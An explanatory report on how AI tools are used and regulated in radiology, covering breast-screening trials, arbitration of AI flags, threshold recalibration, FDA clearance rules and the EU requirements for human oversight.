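The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7%, and the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, because it would have missed only those 20 cancers. But the calculation leaves out interval cancers, so it is weak evidence for rule-out.

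### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tags in the worklist before deciding. Some read all the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer, where they could go through them quickly, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the usual software let them enlarge all four views at once, which the AI viewer at first did not, and because a consensus conference is easier when everyone has drawn their marks in the same program.

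This habit put easy mammograms in the AI group and difficult ones in the control group. The researchers called the bias severe and changed their analysis plan. For each mammogram, they estimated the probability that a radiologist would use the AI viewer, given the pair of readers and whether the AI had tagged the mammogram normal. They gave the most weight to mammograms with a probability near 50%, so pairs who nearly always or nearly never used the viewer count for little in the analysis.

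| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in cancer detection, to 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). It also turns a 16% increase in recalls into a 2.5% reduction that could be due to chance. Both headline results therefore depend on the statistical model.

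In one of several tests of the model, the researchers ran a placebo analysis, which should find no effect if the adjustment works. The difference was 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. They took this as a sign that no bias remains, but the interval doesn't rule out a bias more than half the size of the reported gain. The model also treats all mammograms without a "normal" tag alike. Among those, 3.7% in the AI group scored high enough to trigger an alert, compared with 3.3% in the control group, so the AI group may have contained slightly more cancer.

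The safety net count is more convincing because it doesn't depend on comparing the two groups. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. Even if a colleague would have caught some of them, the check probably found many cancers that ordinary double reading would have missed.

The benefit to those women is harder to judge. More than half of the adjusted gain was ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but that increase could be due to chance. As in MASAI, some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed. Vara staff were among the researchers.

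### Would the same check work on other scans?

A hospital that wants a post-read check for CT or fracture X-rays cannot assume that PRAIM's figures will apply. In German screening, a panel reviews the alerts that radiologists accept and can reject false ones. A radiologist reading wrist X-rays at night usually has no panel, so she would have to catch false alerts herself. If she accepted one, a patient could be put in a cast unnecessarily.

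Her alerts would be right more often, though, because fractures are common in an emergency department. Suppose 200 of 1,000 X-rays show a fracture and the radiologist misses 10. If the AI flags half of her misses and 5% of the 800 normal X-rays, she sees 5 correct alerts and 40 false ones, or eight false alerts for each correct one. If a disease affected only 5 in 1,000 patients and the error rates were the same, she would see about 400 false alerts for each correct one. A threshold that is tolerable in one department may therefore produce too many false alerts to be useful in another.

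### The UK accuracy study

AIMS, a British research programme, studied AI as an independent second reader, using software from Google, whose staff took part in the research. It published two companion papers in March 2026. For the first, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the software on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services.

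The researchers counted any cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. The UK screens every three years, so this includes interval cancers and those found at the next screening round. Many of these were probably not visible on that mammogram, which makes every reader's sensitivity look low.

| | First human reader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all cancers within 39 months | 43.7% | 54.1% |
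| Specificity | 95.2% | 94.3% |
| Women flagged for recall | 5.5% | 6.5% |

The AI flagged 25% of the interval cancers and 25% of the next-round cancers, but it marked the exact lesion in only a little over half of these. In the others, it flagged the right woman but marked the wrong place or only part of the problem.

The software did especially well on women attending for the first time. It would have recalled 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and found slightly more cancer. This makes sense because human readers usually compare a new mammogram with earlier ones, which they can't do at a first screen, while the software never uses earlier mammograms.

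Kelly and colleagues then simulated replacing the second reader with the AI and reported 17.7% more cancers detected. They calculated that figure before arbitration, so it includes every cancer that either the first reader or the AI flagged. A woman benefits only if the arbitrators agree to recall her.

### What the arbitrators did

The second AIMS paper, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), tested that step with data from 50,000 women at two London centres, of whom 45,602 remained after exclusions. For each woman, it compared two arrangements: the original first reader with the original second reader, and the same first reader with the AI. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated all 8,732 cases that needed it across both arrangements. They saw the current and earlier mammograms, then the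 first reader's notes and either the second reader's notes or the AI's marks.

After arbitration, reading with AI performed about as well as reading by two humans. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. Reading with AI met the trial's non-inferiority criterion for both measures.

The totals are similar despite a large change during arbitration. The next table converts the published percentages into numbers of women. "Flagged" means that at least one of the two readers wanted a recall.

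| Cancers | Two human readers: flagged | Two human readers: recalled | Reader plus AI: flagged | Reader plus AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Found at the next round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

With AI as the second reader, 70 more women with cancer were candidates for recall, but after arbitration the difference fell to nine. Most of this drop came from cancers that doctors diagnosed later, the ones screening programmes hope to find early with AI.

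The benefit of a second reader depends on how many cancers it flags that the first reader missed, and how many of those the arbitrators recall. Of the interval and next-round cancers, the first reader or the AI flagged 124, and the arbitrators recalled 31 (25%). With two human readers, at least one flagged 51, and the arbitrators recalled 21 (41%). So the AI arrangement sent 2.4 times as many of these cancers to recall or arbitration but led to only 1.5 times as many recalls. If the arbitrators had recalled 41% of the flagged cancers in both arrangements, the AI arrangement would have recalled about 51 of these women, 20 more than it did.

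Warren and colleagues point out that studies that simulate arbitration cannot fully predict how people will weigh an AI's opinion, so a simulation could miss a gap like this one.

### Were the arbitrators wrong to overrule the AI?

The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI: 13 cancers found at the original screen, 28 interval cancers and 52 cancers found at the next round. They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false recalls, sparing about 25 women without cancer further tests for every woman with cancer who was not recalled.

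Arbitrators had difficulty deciding which women to recall. Of the women the AI flagged but whose original screening found no cancer, only about one in 30 developed it within 39 months, so recalling them all would have overwhelmed the clinic. The AI gave arbitrators little help in choosing among them. It drew boxes around suspicious areas but showed no score, so a box that barely passed the threshold looked the same as one the software rated highly suspicious.

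Some of its correct recalls also rested on the wrong evidence. Expert readers had recorded the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. Among these:

- the AI had marked only the cancer in 24 women;
- it had marked the cancer and at least one harmless area in 20;
- it had marked one cancer but not another in 4;
- it had failed to mark the cancer correctly in 36.

In that last group, an arbitrator who looked at the box, saw healthy tissue and dismissed it made a reasonable decision. The study counts this as overruling a correct recall, even though the AI had marked the wrong place. In the group of 24, the mark was in the right place and there was nothing to distract the arbitrator, who still dismissed it.

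Earlier mammograms probably contributed. They were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all cases arbitrated with AI. A radiologist will tend to call a shadow harmless if it looked the same three years ago, and she knows that the software has not analyzed the older image. This reasoning is usually sound, but a slow-growing cancer can also look stable. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers said the AI was unreliable when earlier images were available, and 12 said it tended to overcall calcifications.

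Inexperience may also have mattered. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, though their training included 100 practice cases with the answers. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers might get better at recognising cancers flagged by AI if they regularly learned which of the flags they dismissed turned out to be cancer.

Even a perfect arbitrator might not have helped all 93 women. As in the simulations, no one actually recalled them, and further tests might have found nothing. Overruling the AI therefore probably harmed fewer than 93 women. The same doubt applies to the extra cancers that the AI arrangement appears to have found.

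### Real disagreements in Stockholm

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, avoided that uncertainty because doctors examined the women it recalled. Two radiologists and Lunit's software each read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and neither radiologist saw the other's opinion or the software's (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it while viewing the AI's score and marks, then decided whether to recall the woman.

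One radiologist plus AI led to 261 cancer diagnoses, compared with 250 for two radiologists. All three readers together led to 269. Of these, the AI alone flagged 19 and the second radiologist alone flagged eight. The comparison is weakened because the panel could see the AI's output in every case, including those that only radiologists had flagged, so the result for two radiologists does not describe screening without AI.

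A follow-up study covered in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* sorted the panel's decisions by who had flagged the mammogram. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Who flagged it | Panel recalled the woman | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
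| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 283 |

The panel was about three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by a single radiologist as one flagged only by the AI, but the AI's flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses. The panel also recalled more than half of the women flagged by both radiologists but not the AI, although only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, doctors found invasive cancer in 13% of women recalled on the AI's flag and 3% of those recalled on one radiologist's.

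The table cannot show whether the panel distrusted the AI or should have recalled more of the women it flagged. Suppose the AI alone flagged 1,000 women, 46 of whom had a lesion that was obvious once someone pointed to it, and the panel recalled only those 46. Many of them would have cancer even if the other 954 women were all healthy, and in that case recalling more women would add only false alarms. Whether the panel recalled too few depends on how many of the dismissed women later developed cancer, which the researchers plan to count. AIMS already includes that follow-up, and its results suggest that panels do dismiss some real cancers.

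The results for women flagged only by radiologists are easier to act on. The panel recalled many of these women but found very little cancer, so stricter criteria for recall might spare many who are healthy. Stricter criteria would also miss some cancers that the AI had missed.

### How much extra arbitration?

Replacing a reader with AI removes nearly half of the ordinary reads but creates more disagreements. In the Stockholm trial, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2023), this change would save 100,000 reads per 100,000 women and add 1,562 consensus discussions. If each discussion takes as long as five reads, the extra discussions would cancel about 8% of the saving. Recalls would still fall by 4%, because the consensus panel dismissed most of the AI's false alarms.

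The increase was larger in AIMS and depended on local arbitration rules. One London centre arbitrates only disagreements, while the other arbitrates every case that either reader wants to recall.

| | Arbitrated with two readers | Arbitrated with reader plus AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre that arbitrates disagreements | 891 (3.9%) | 2,158 (9.4%) | 142% |
| Centre that arbitrates every recall | 2,558 (11.3%) | 3,125 (13.8%) | 22% |

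The rise was smaller at the second centre because its panels already reviewed many cases. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, again assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single read. But under that assumption, their published counts give a reduction of about a third at both centres. Kelly and colleagues give a similar figure, 32%, for the five services in their study.

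Cutting reading time by a third is a large saving, but it isn't spread evenly across staff. Some services let radiographers do ordinary reads but not arbitration, so they would save the time of people who are easier to replace and need more from senior readers, who are the scarcest. Arbitration would also become more tedious, since 93% of the cases that the AIMS panels reviewed came from women without cancer.

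The AI could not process the mammograms of 8.7% of the London women, including those with breast implants or more than the standard four images, so a centre would still need two human readers for them.

### When the software met new machines

Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI live at two services, covering 12 London screening sites, between November 2023 and February 2024. It analysed mammograms from 9,266 women, but its results did not affect their care. The median time from mammogram to AI result was 18 minutes, compared with two days for the first human read.

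The researchers had set the AI's threshold using mammograms from 2016. With that threshold, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other in the first weeks, while the human first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. If the AI's flags had counted, the arbitration panels would have had far more cases to review than planned.

The researchers raised the threshold after about two weeks because they wanted the AI's flag rate to be no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. At the first service, the AI then flagged 6.7% and the reader 4.7%, which just met the target. At the second, the AI flagged 10%, still more than twice the reader's rate.

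A newer model of mammography machine was one likely cause. In the older data, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on the newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. Human readers had also become more selective since 2016. The AI's AUC stayed at 0.98 throughout, the same as in the retrospective study. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a service that monitored only AUC would have missed the problem.

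The live test also revealed practical obstacles. Eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed used paper for their reading process. The national screening software had no automatic way to record an AI result, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI does not provide.

### The UK trial of AI as second reader

None of these studies randomly assigned women to have AI in place of the second reader. EDITH, a UK trial, is meant to do so. The UK government's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* announced in February 2025 that nearly 700,000 women would take part, and BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported a start that April. But the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres and a planned first enrolment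 date of 1 May 2026.

The ISRCTN registry listed the trial as recruiting in July 2026, but that does not confirm that any woman had joined. The status probably changed automatically on the planned date, because it was "Not yet recruiting" in April and nobody had edited the entry since November 2025. Enrolment should continue until November 2028.

EDITH will randomly assign clinic days to one of three arrangements. On some days, two people will read each mammogram as usual. On others, AI will replace the second reader. On the rest, AI will route low-risk mammograms to one reader and high-risk ones to two, much as in MASAI, with the highest-risk cases always going to arbitration. Women whose mammograms the AI cannot read will have two human readers but stay in their assigned group for the analysis, so the results should reflect how each arrangement would work across a whole programme.

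The trial will test whether either use of AI finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, with no more than two extra recalls. That target is demanding for the second-reader group, because replacing the second reader in the AIMS arbitration study raised detection only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000. Unless EDITH's arbitrators accept more of the AI's correct recalls, or its software gives them better reasons to, the trial could find that AI saves reading time without finding noticeably more cancer. The first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, and the final one will follow the women for more than three years or through a second screening round.

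Early results from other countries are more encouraging. In *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening*, Allegretto reports a Dutch study in which one reader plus AI found more cancers than two readers, in both dense and less dense breasts. As with the first AIMS paper, patients benefit from these extra detections only if the people who settle disagreements act on them.

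## What do current rules and professional guidance require?

In the United States, a company that wants to sell radiology AI must tell the FDA what the software is for, and its answer largely determines the evidence it must provide. The four CAD classes all belong to class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk levels. Before selling one of these products, the company submits a premarket notification, called a 510(k). The FDA must find the product "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market (Federal Register, 2025).

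### The evidence behind each US class

CADt software may flag a scan but may not mark a location in it, under 21 CFR 892.2080 (reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*). The regulation requires evidence that triage is effective, for example "improved time to review of prioritized images", and that the algorithm behind the flags is accurate.

Detection and diagnosis software gives radiologists more information, so FDA also wants to know how well they perform when using it. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US radiology regulation, explains that makers of these products should test the software alone and run a reader study, in which doctors read the same scans with and without the software. The table combines the regulations with the expectations listed in Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD*.

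| Class | Regulation (21 CFR) | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| CADt (triage) | 892.2080 | The flags are accurate and triage is effective |
| CADe (detection) | 892.2070 | The software is accurate alone and helps readers |
| CADx (diagnosis) | 892.2060 | The same, sometimes with biopsy results or long follow-up as the reference |
| CADe/x (both) | 892.2090 | The CADe and CADx requirements combined |

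The difference can be large in practice. For Chest-CAD, a detection program for chest X-rays, 24 readers assessed 238 cases with and without the software. For another product in the same table of *From X-Rays to AI*, the evidence includes a time to notification of 30 seconds. That figure measures how quickly the software works, not whether anyone opens the scan sooner. In the embolism study, the median radiologist received nearly all alerts after opening the scan.

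The triage regulation's example also covers only the prioritised images. A manufacturer could follow it without measuring how much longer unflagged patients wait, or whether radiologists read those patients' scans less carefully. Reader studies come closer to measuring clinical risk, but they usually report average performance. A tool that helps readers find most cancers can pass even if readers do much worse on the few it misses.

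A product's label can also specify when the radiologist should see the output. Allix5, which FDA authorised in May 2025, estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from her screening mammogram. According to the record reproduced by Innolitics, radiologists should consider the result only after they have finished interpreting the mammogram. This instruction prevents anchoring only if the hospital's software withholds the result until then.

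### What a hospital may do with a cleared product

An FDA clearance limits what the maker may claim about its software. FDA cleared RadLogics' AlphaPoint software in 2012 for "review, analysis, and interchange of CT chest images". The agency later sent the company a warning letter about claims that went beyond that use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA hits RadLogics with warning letter*. FDA considered the software "adulterated" and "misbranded" because RadLogics had no approval to support its performance claims.

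Hospitals have more freedom because FDA regulates products and largely leaves the practice of medicine to doctors. For example, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage flags chest X-rays with a suspected pneumothorax or pleural effusion, and the record on Innolitics describes it as a "prioritization-only" tool. If a hospital has no radiologist at night and its emergency doctors start sending patients home when their X-rays have no flag, the hospital is using the tool for something close to rule-out, even though the software and its label haven't changed. A patient with pneumonia could be sent home because the software isn't designed to detect it.

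The American College of Radiology (2026) warned FDA that vague descriptions of the intended user have sometimes led to uses beyond what FDA would consider the practice of medicine, and that such uses may meaningfully change a product's risk. FDA responded to a similar problem with stroke software in a 2022 letter, but relied on hospitals to change their own behaviour.

### The petition to skip premarket review

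In October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned FDA to exempt many new products in these four classes from the 510(k) requirement. Under the proposal, a company with one CADt clearance could have launched further CADt products without premarket review. A clearance in any one of the other three classes would have let a company launch new products in all three without that review.

In return, companies would have had to monitor their products after sale, let hospitals export the AI results, and put the instructions inside the user interface. They could have supplied their products only to sites that trained staff to use them and whose users were qualified to interpret the images without them.

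Harrison.ai mainly complained that US rules push companies towards products that each look for one condition. Quibim, another AI vendor, agreed and told the FDA that narrow clearances "do not reflect the clinical reality" of radiology, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. Lunit argued that repeating the clearance process for every minor update or new type of lesion adds little safety when the maker is experienced.

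The complaint has some merit for prioritisation. In the simulated brain CT queue, patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage could have avoided their longer wait if the software had also looked for that condition. However, a tool that looks for 100 findings may flag so much of the worklist that a flag no longer saves much time, which is a reason to test it in a queue before it is sold.

All three companies had a commercial interest in the exemption, but not all vendors supported it. RevealDx, which had just obtained its own clearance, asked FDA to reject the petition because methods for monitoring these products after sale were not well established. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, and the Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging also opposed it.

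### The radiologists' societies

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition. It warned that AI failures can be silent, appearing as missed findings, delayed diagnoses or "inappropriate triage" rather than as obvious malfunctions. It added that a company's good mammography product is little evidence that its lung nodule software will work.

ACR took no position on the petition, but it listed changes it wanted if FDA granted it. A company would need an earlier clearance in the same class, and experience with flat chest X-rays would not count towards software for three-dimensional CT. Companies would also have to publish a summary of each exempt product, since these products would not have the 510(k) summaries that hospitals now rely on.

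The college was also concerned about who would validate and monitor AI, since US practices receive no dedicated payment for this work. A large hospital may be able to absorb the cost, but a small practice will mostly have to trust the manufacturer.

One of ACR's suggestions is hard to reconcile with the reading experiments. The college argued that if every user is qualified to interpret the images alone, FDA could consider relying on the software's standalone accuracy and not require proof that it improves readers' performance. Harrison.ai favours a similar change. But in Taib and colleagues' study, experienced NHS readers using the AI found far fewer of the cancers it missed than they did when reading alone. Some of that fall may have had other causes, but a test of the software alone could not have detected it.

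### Why FDA refused

FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. By law, the petition would have been granted automatically if FDA had not responded within 180 days. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* dates the submission to 22 October, so the refusal came about three weeks before the deadline.

*FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* (Carey) describes FDA's 16-page decision letter. FDA argued that a past clearance does not show that a company will develop its next product well. Over several years, FDA had put every submission under one CAD product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of the companies that submitted them already had a CAD clearance.

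Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure. Its response, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, argues that if every submission runs into trouble, the evidence requirements should be reconsidered. The figure alone is not enough to decide between the two conclusions. It would help to know how often holds led companies to correct real weaknesses in their products, and how often companies only supplied more paperwork.

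#### The classes are not interchangeable

FDA also rejected the idea that clearance for one type of software (detection, diagnosis or combined) could replace clearance for another. Suppose a radiologist selects a suspicious spot on a mammogram, and a diagnosis (CADx) program estimates how likely it is to be cancer. To test the program, its maker needs spots already known to be cancerous or harmless and has to check that the cancers score higher.

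If the company then builds a CADe program, the software has to search the whole mammogram, and it can now miss a cancer or mark healthy tissue that no radiologist would have selected. The first test measured neither error, so passing it is weak evidence of how well the new product works.

This argument applied only to those three classes, because Harrison.ai had already proposed treating triage separately. It also has a limit that matters to hospitals, since one class can cover several uses. For example, a CADe product may be a concurrent aid or a post-read check.

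#### Users cannot reliably notice the errors

When FDA considers an exemption, one factor is whether users would readily detect a change in the product before it caused harm. Harrison.ai argued that they would, because radiologists look at the same images as the software and can run routine tests. FDA disagreed, noting that for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the AI was right until after it has contributed to a misdiagnosis. For example, when a screening mammogram looks suspicious, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell a correct flag from a false one.

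A radiologist would find it hard to notice a drop in an AI tool's sensitivity after a software update. In a hypothetical example, she reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, 25 of which show cancer, and an update lowers the AI's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The AI now misses 5 of those cancers a year on average, instead of 2.5. She can notice the extra misses only if she finds the cancers herself, and even then two or three more in a year would look like chance. If she misses them too, she sees only a few more unmarked mammograms among thousands.

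Monitoring many cases together works better for some errors. In the AIMS live test, researchers noticed the software's high flag rate within weeks. But most flagged women are healthy. In the invented example, the updated software would flag only 2.5 fewer cancers a year, which would barely change the total number of flags. A programme would have to wait for interval cancers to learn that the software was missing more disease.

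FDA's point is even stronger for rule-out, since no radiologist looks at the scans that the AI clears.

#### Updates without a new clearance

FDA suggested that companies use a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the maker specifies updates in advance so that it can release them without a new 510(k) each time. RSNA wants FDA to make these plans mandatory. Harrison.ai replied that the plans do not solve its main problem, the evidence FDA demands for software that covers many findings.

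An approved update can still disrupt a department that relies on a fixed cut-off. For example, the newer version of Transpara gives the top score to more cancers, which changes which women get a second reader under a MASAI-style rule. RSNA therefore wants vendors to publish detailed version histories and keep old versions available so that hospitals can compare them.

### Human oversight in the European Union

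Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the high-risk rules to two later dates. The later date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

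Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Taib's experienced readers presumably knew that software can miss cancers. Article 14 also does not state that a person must examine every case. With a concurrent aid, oversight can mean that the radiologist is free to disagree with a mark. When AI rules out scans, she cannot override decisions about scans she never sees, so oversight would have to come from audits, cut-offs and the power to switch the system off. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.

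### Guidance from professional bodies

Besides commenting on FDA's rules, ACR runs the ARCH-AI programme, which recognises imaging practices that introduce AI safely and effectively, and the Assess-AI registry, which compares a product's performance at one site with national benchmarks. It has also drafted a practice parameter (a formal statement of good practice) for its council to consider in spring 2026. ACR intends the document to inform a future accreditation programme that would address how each practice oversees its AI before, during and after installation.

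A registry could help with errors that individual radiologists cannot see. FDA's existing database of device problems depends on someone filing a complaint, but ACR points out that radiologists who disagree with the AI rarely file one and instead write their own conclusion in the report.

In their comments to FDA, both US societies focus on the quality of the product and of local monitoring. Neither specifies whether radiologists should see the AI output before or after their own read, or who should settle a disagreement. ACR insists that users be able to interpret images unaided. This requirement suits most roles, but it offers no protection when a hospital's workflow doesn't have anyone interpret the image.

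RSNA notes that practices often run several AI tools at once. Tools with similar purposes may use different formats and thresholds, and one vendor may not see how its product affects another's. RSNA therefore wants hospitals, as well as vendors, to be able to report problems directly to the FDA.

In European breast screening, AI may replace one of the two readers. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations include two forms of double reading, independent and by consensus. A programme that replaces one reader with AI has to choose between them, because a radiologist who sees the AI's opinion first is no longer giving an independent opinion.

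### What jurors think of the order of reading

US radiologists also have to consider how a jury might judge a missed diagnosis. In an experiment by Michael Bernstein, whose simulation of rule-out thresholds appeared earlier, jurors were significantly more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI feedback already available, than if she had read it first without AI and then again with it. Bernstein told AJMC that reading twice takes longer but probably reduces legal liability for a missed finding.

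Reading the scan before seeing the AI's output does not necessarily make the patient safer, though a jury may see it as a sign of care. The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output rarely changed their minds afterwards. A recorded first opinion could also hurt the radiologist in court. If she initially called a scan suspicious but changed her mind because the AI found nothing, the patient's lawyer could show that she had been right the first time.

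Jurors also seem to judge a radiologist more harshly for missing disease that the AI flagged than for missing it without using AI. Bernstein suspects that people overestimate AI's accuracy. In other experiments, participants who knew the AI's error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with it.

The AIMS arbitration shows why the error rate matters. A juror who heard about only one of the women whose cancer the AI had flagged and the arbitrators had dismissed might well think the arbitrators careless. But if they had accepted every flag for fear of a lawsuit, they would have recalled about 25 women without cancer for each additional woman with it.

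These were experiments, and a real trial would include expert witnesses and arguments about the accepted standard of care. The ACR warned that changes in a product's regulatory status could also affect how courts interpret that standard. Bernstein's comparisons all involve a radiologist who looked at the scan and made a decision. With rule-out, a jury would instead have to judge the hospital that chose the cut-off, the company that made the software, or both.

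## What would a practice guideline have to specify for each role?

A hospital that buys a cleared product still has to decide how its own staff will use it. In 2026 the American College of Radiology announced that its council had approved the college's draft practice parameter. Under it, practices are to keep an inventory of their AI tools, test each one locally, monitor it and set rules for when to stop using it. The parameter covers tools as different as worklist triage and generative AI, and gives no waiting times, thresholds or audit sizes. A department has to choose those itself, and the right choices depend on the tool's role.

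### The role and what it excludes

A specification should name the role, the scans and the disease, and list the uses it forbids. For prioritisation, it should forbid sending a patient home or skipping a read because the tool did not flag the scan. Without that rule, a night shift short of radiologists can end up using the tool to rule out disease. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* accepts diagnostic use of triage software only if the practice has made an informed decision to use it off-label.

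A guideline for rule-out also has to define "normal". Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that studies define it differently, and that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT even if the X-ray is normal. In their proposed workflow, the patient's doctor can ask a radiologist to read the X-ray, which protects patients whose symptoms the software doesn't know about. UK rules currently require a person to sign off every report, so the law there would have to change before this workflow could be used.

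### The threshold and who may change it

A threshold that suits one role can be wasteful in another. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added Transpara to the double reading of 15,356 German women's mammograms. The radiologists read without AI, and every scan that Transpara gave its top score of 10 then went to a consensus conference. Of the 115 cancers found, the AI alone flagged 10, and it missed 13 that the radiologists flagged.

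The researchers then calculated the effect of a different cut-off, which added scans with a score of 9 if the AI had marked a dense area and dropped some scans with faint calcifications. The AI would have flagged five of the 13 cancers it had missed, but its total flags would have risen from 1,223 to 1,759. If the AI replaces a radiologist, those five cancers could justify the extra flags. If it is a third reader, flagging them would have added nothing, because a radiologist had already done so. The new cut-off would help in that role only if the newly flagged scans also contained cancers that everyone had missed.

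Workload also affects the choice of threshold. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, the AI flagged about 11% of mammograms for extra review during two pilots. The clinic switched to a more specific threshold before live use to fit its capacity, and the share fell to 7.4%. That decision is reasonable, but it can leave some patients undiagnosed. The specification should therefore name the group that sets the threshold and require a written estimate of how much disease a new threshold will miss. Neither the vendor nor a single radiologist should be able to change the threshold alone.

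The group also has to be able to act quickly. Before the GEMINI study, the vendor recommended recalibrating the software, but de Vries and colleagues lacked the time and approvals, so they used thresholds from older data. The AI then flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study at the same site.

Before their live test, Kelly and colleagues set a limit on the AI's flag rate and required the predicted number of arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the usual number. They could check both within two weeks, long before they knew which women would develop cancer. These limits control workload, but a tool can meet them while missing more disease.

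The department should run the tool silently on its own patients before anyone sees the output. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that requires this step for every model. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024) ran a mammography tool silently beside double reading in Birmingham for eight months (*Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology*). Human readers recalled 416 women, 78 of whom had cancer. If a tool flagged 90% of 78 cancers, the margin of error on its sensitivity would be about 7 percentage points, so even with eight months of data a department could detect only large problems.

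Silent running also can't show how radiologists will respond to the output. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) recommends a limited trial between offline testing and full deployment, during which the department could observe their response.

### What staff see, and when

For a post-read check, the software should withhold its output until the radiologist has saved a provisional opinion, so that the output can't anchor her first read. She can change her mind later, but the record should keep both opinions to show what she would have decided alone. With a concurrent aid, the department accepts some anchoring and can measure it by having radiologists read a random sample of cases without the software's marks.

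The worklist should distinguish a scan that the AI analysed and left unflagged from one that it could not process or never received. It should never label a scan "normal" based on a tool that checks for only one condition. The parameter encourages manufacturers to report whether the software rejected a scan and why.

### The longest permitted wait

A waiting-time cap protects patients whose disease the AI misses, but a department has to check how often the cap will apply. In the earlier queue example, with 10-minute reads and a load of 80%, the chance that a scan waits longer than t minutes in order of arrival is:

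0.8 × e^(−0.02t)

About 24% of scans would wait longer than one hour, 7% longer than two hours and 2% longer than three. Capping every scan's wait at one hour would move so many scans to the front of the queue that it would undo much of the sorting. A two-hour cap would disturb the order much less. If two hours is too long for the patients in the queue, the department needs another radiologist, because a cap adds no reading time.

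The specification also has to define when timing starts. For patients, the relevant wait begins when the scan ends, not when a radiologist's session starts.

### Who settles disagreements

If the original readers reject an AI alert, someone else should review it. That reviewer should see the AI's mark and score, the earlier scans and the readers' notes. The guideline should also let an alert reopen a case that an arbitration panel has already closed. Four of the 11 extra cancers in GEMINI had been through arbitration before the AI-assisted review.

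The reviewers should record why they dismiss an alert. GEMINI's panel dismissed 1,290 alerts, 54% because the breast looked the same on earlier mammograms, 30% because the marked area looked benign, and 7% because the AI had marked calcified blood vessels. When some of these women later develop cancer, the programme can find out which reasons were least reliable.

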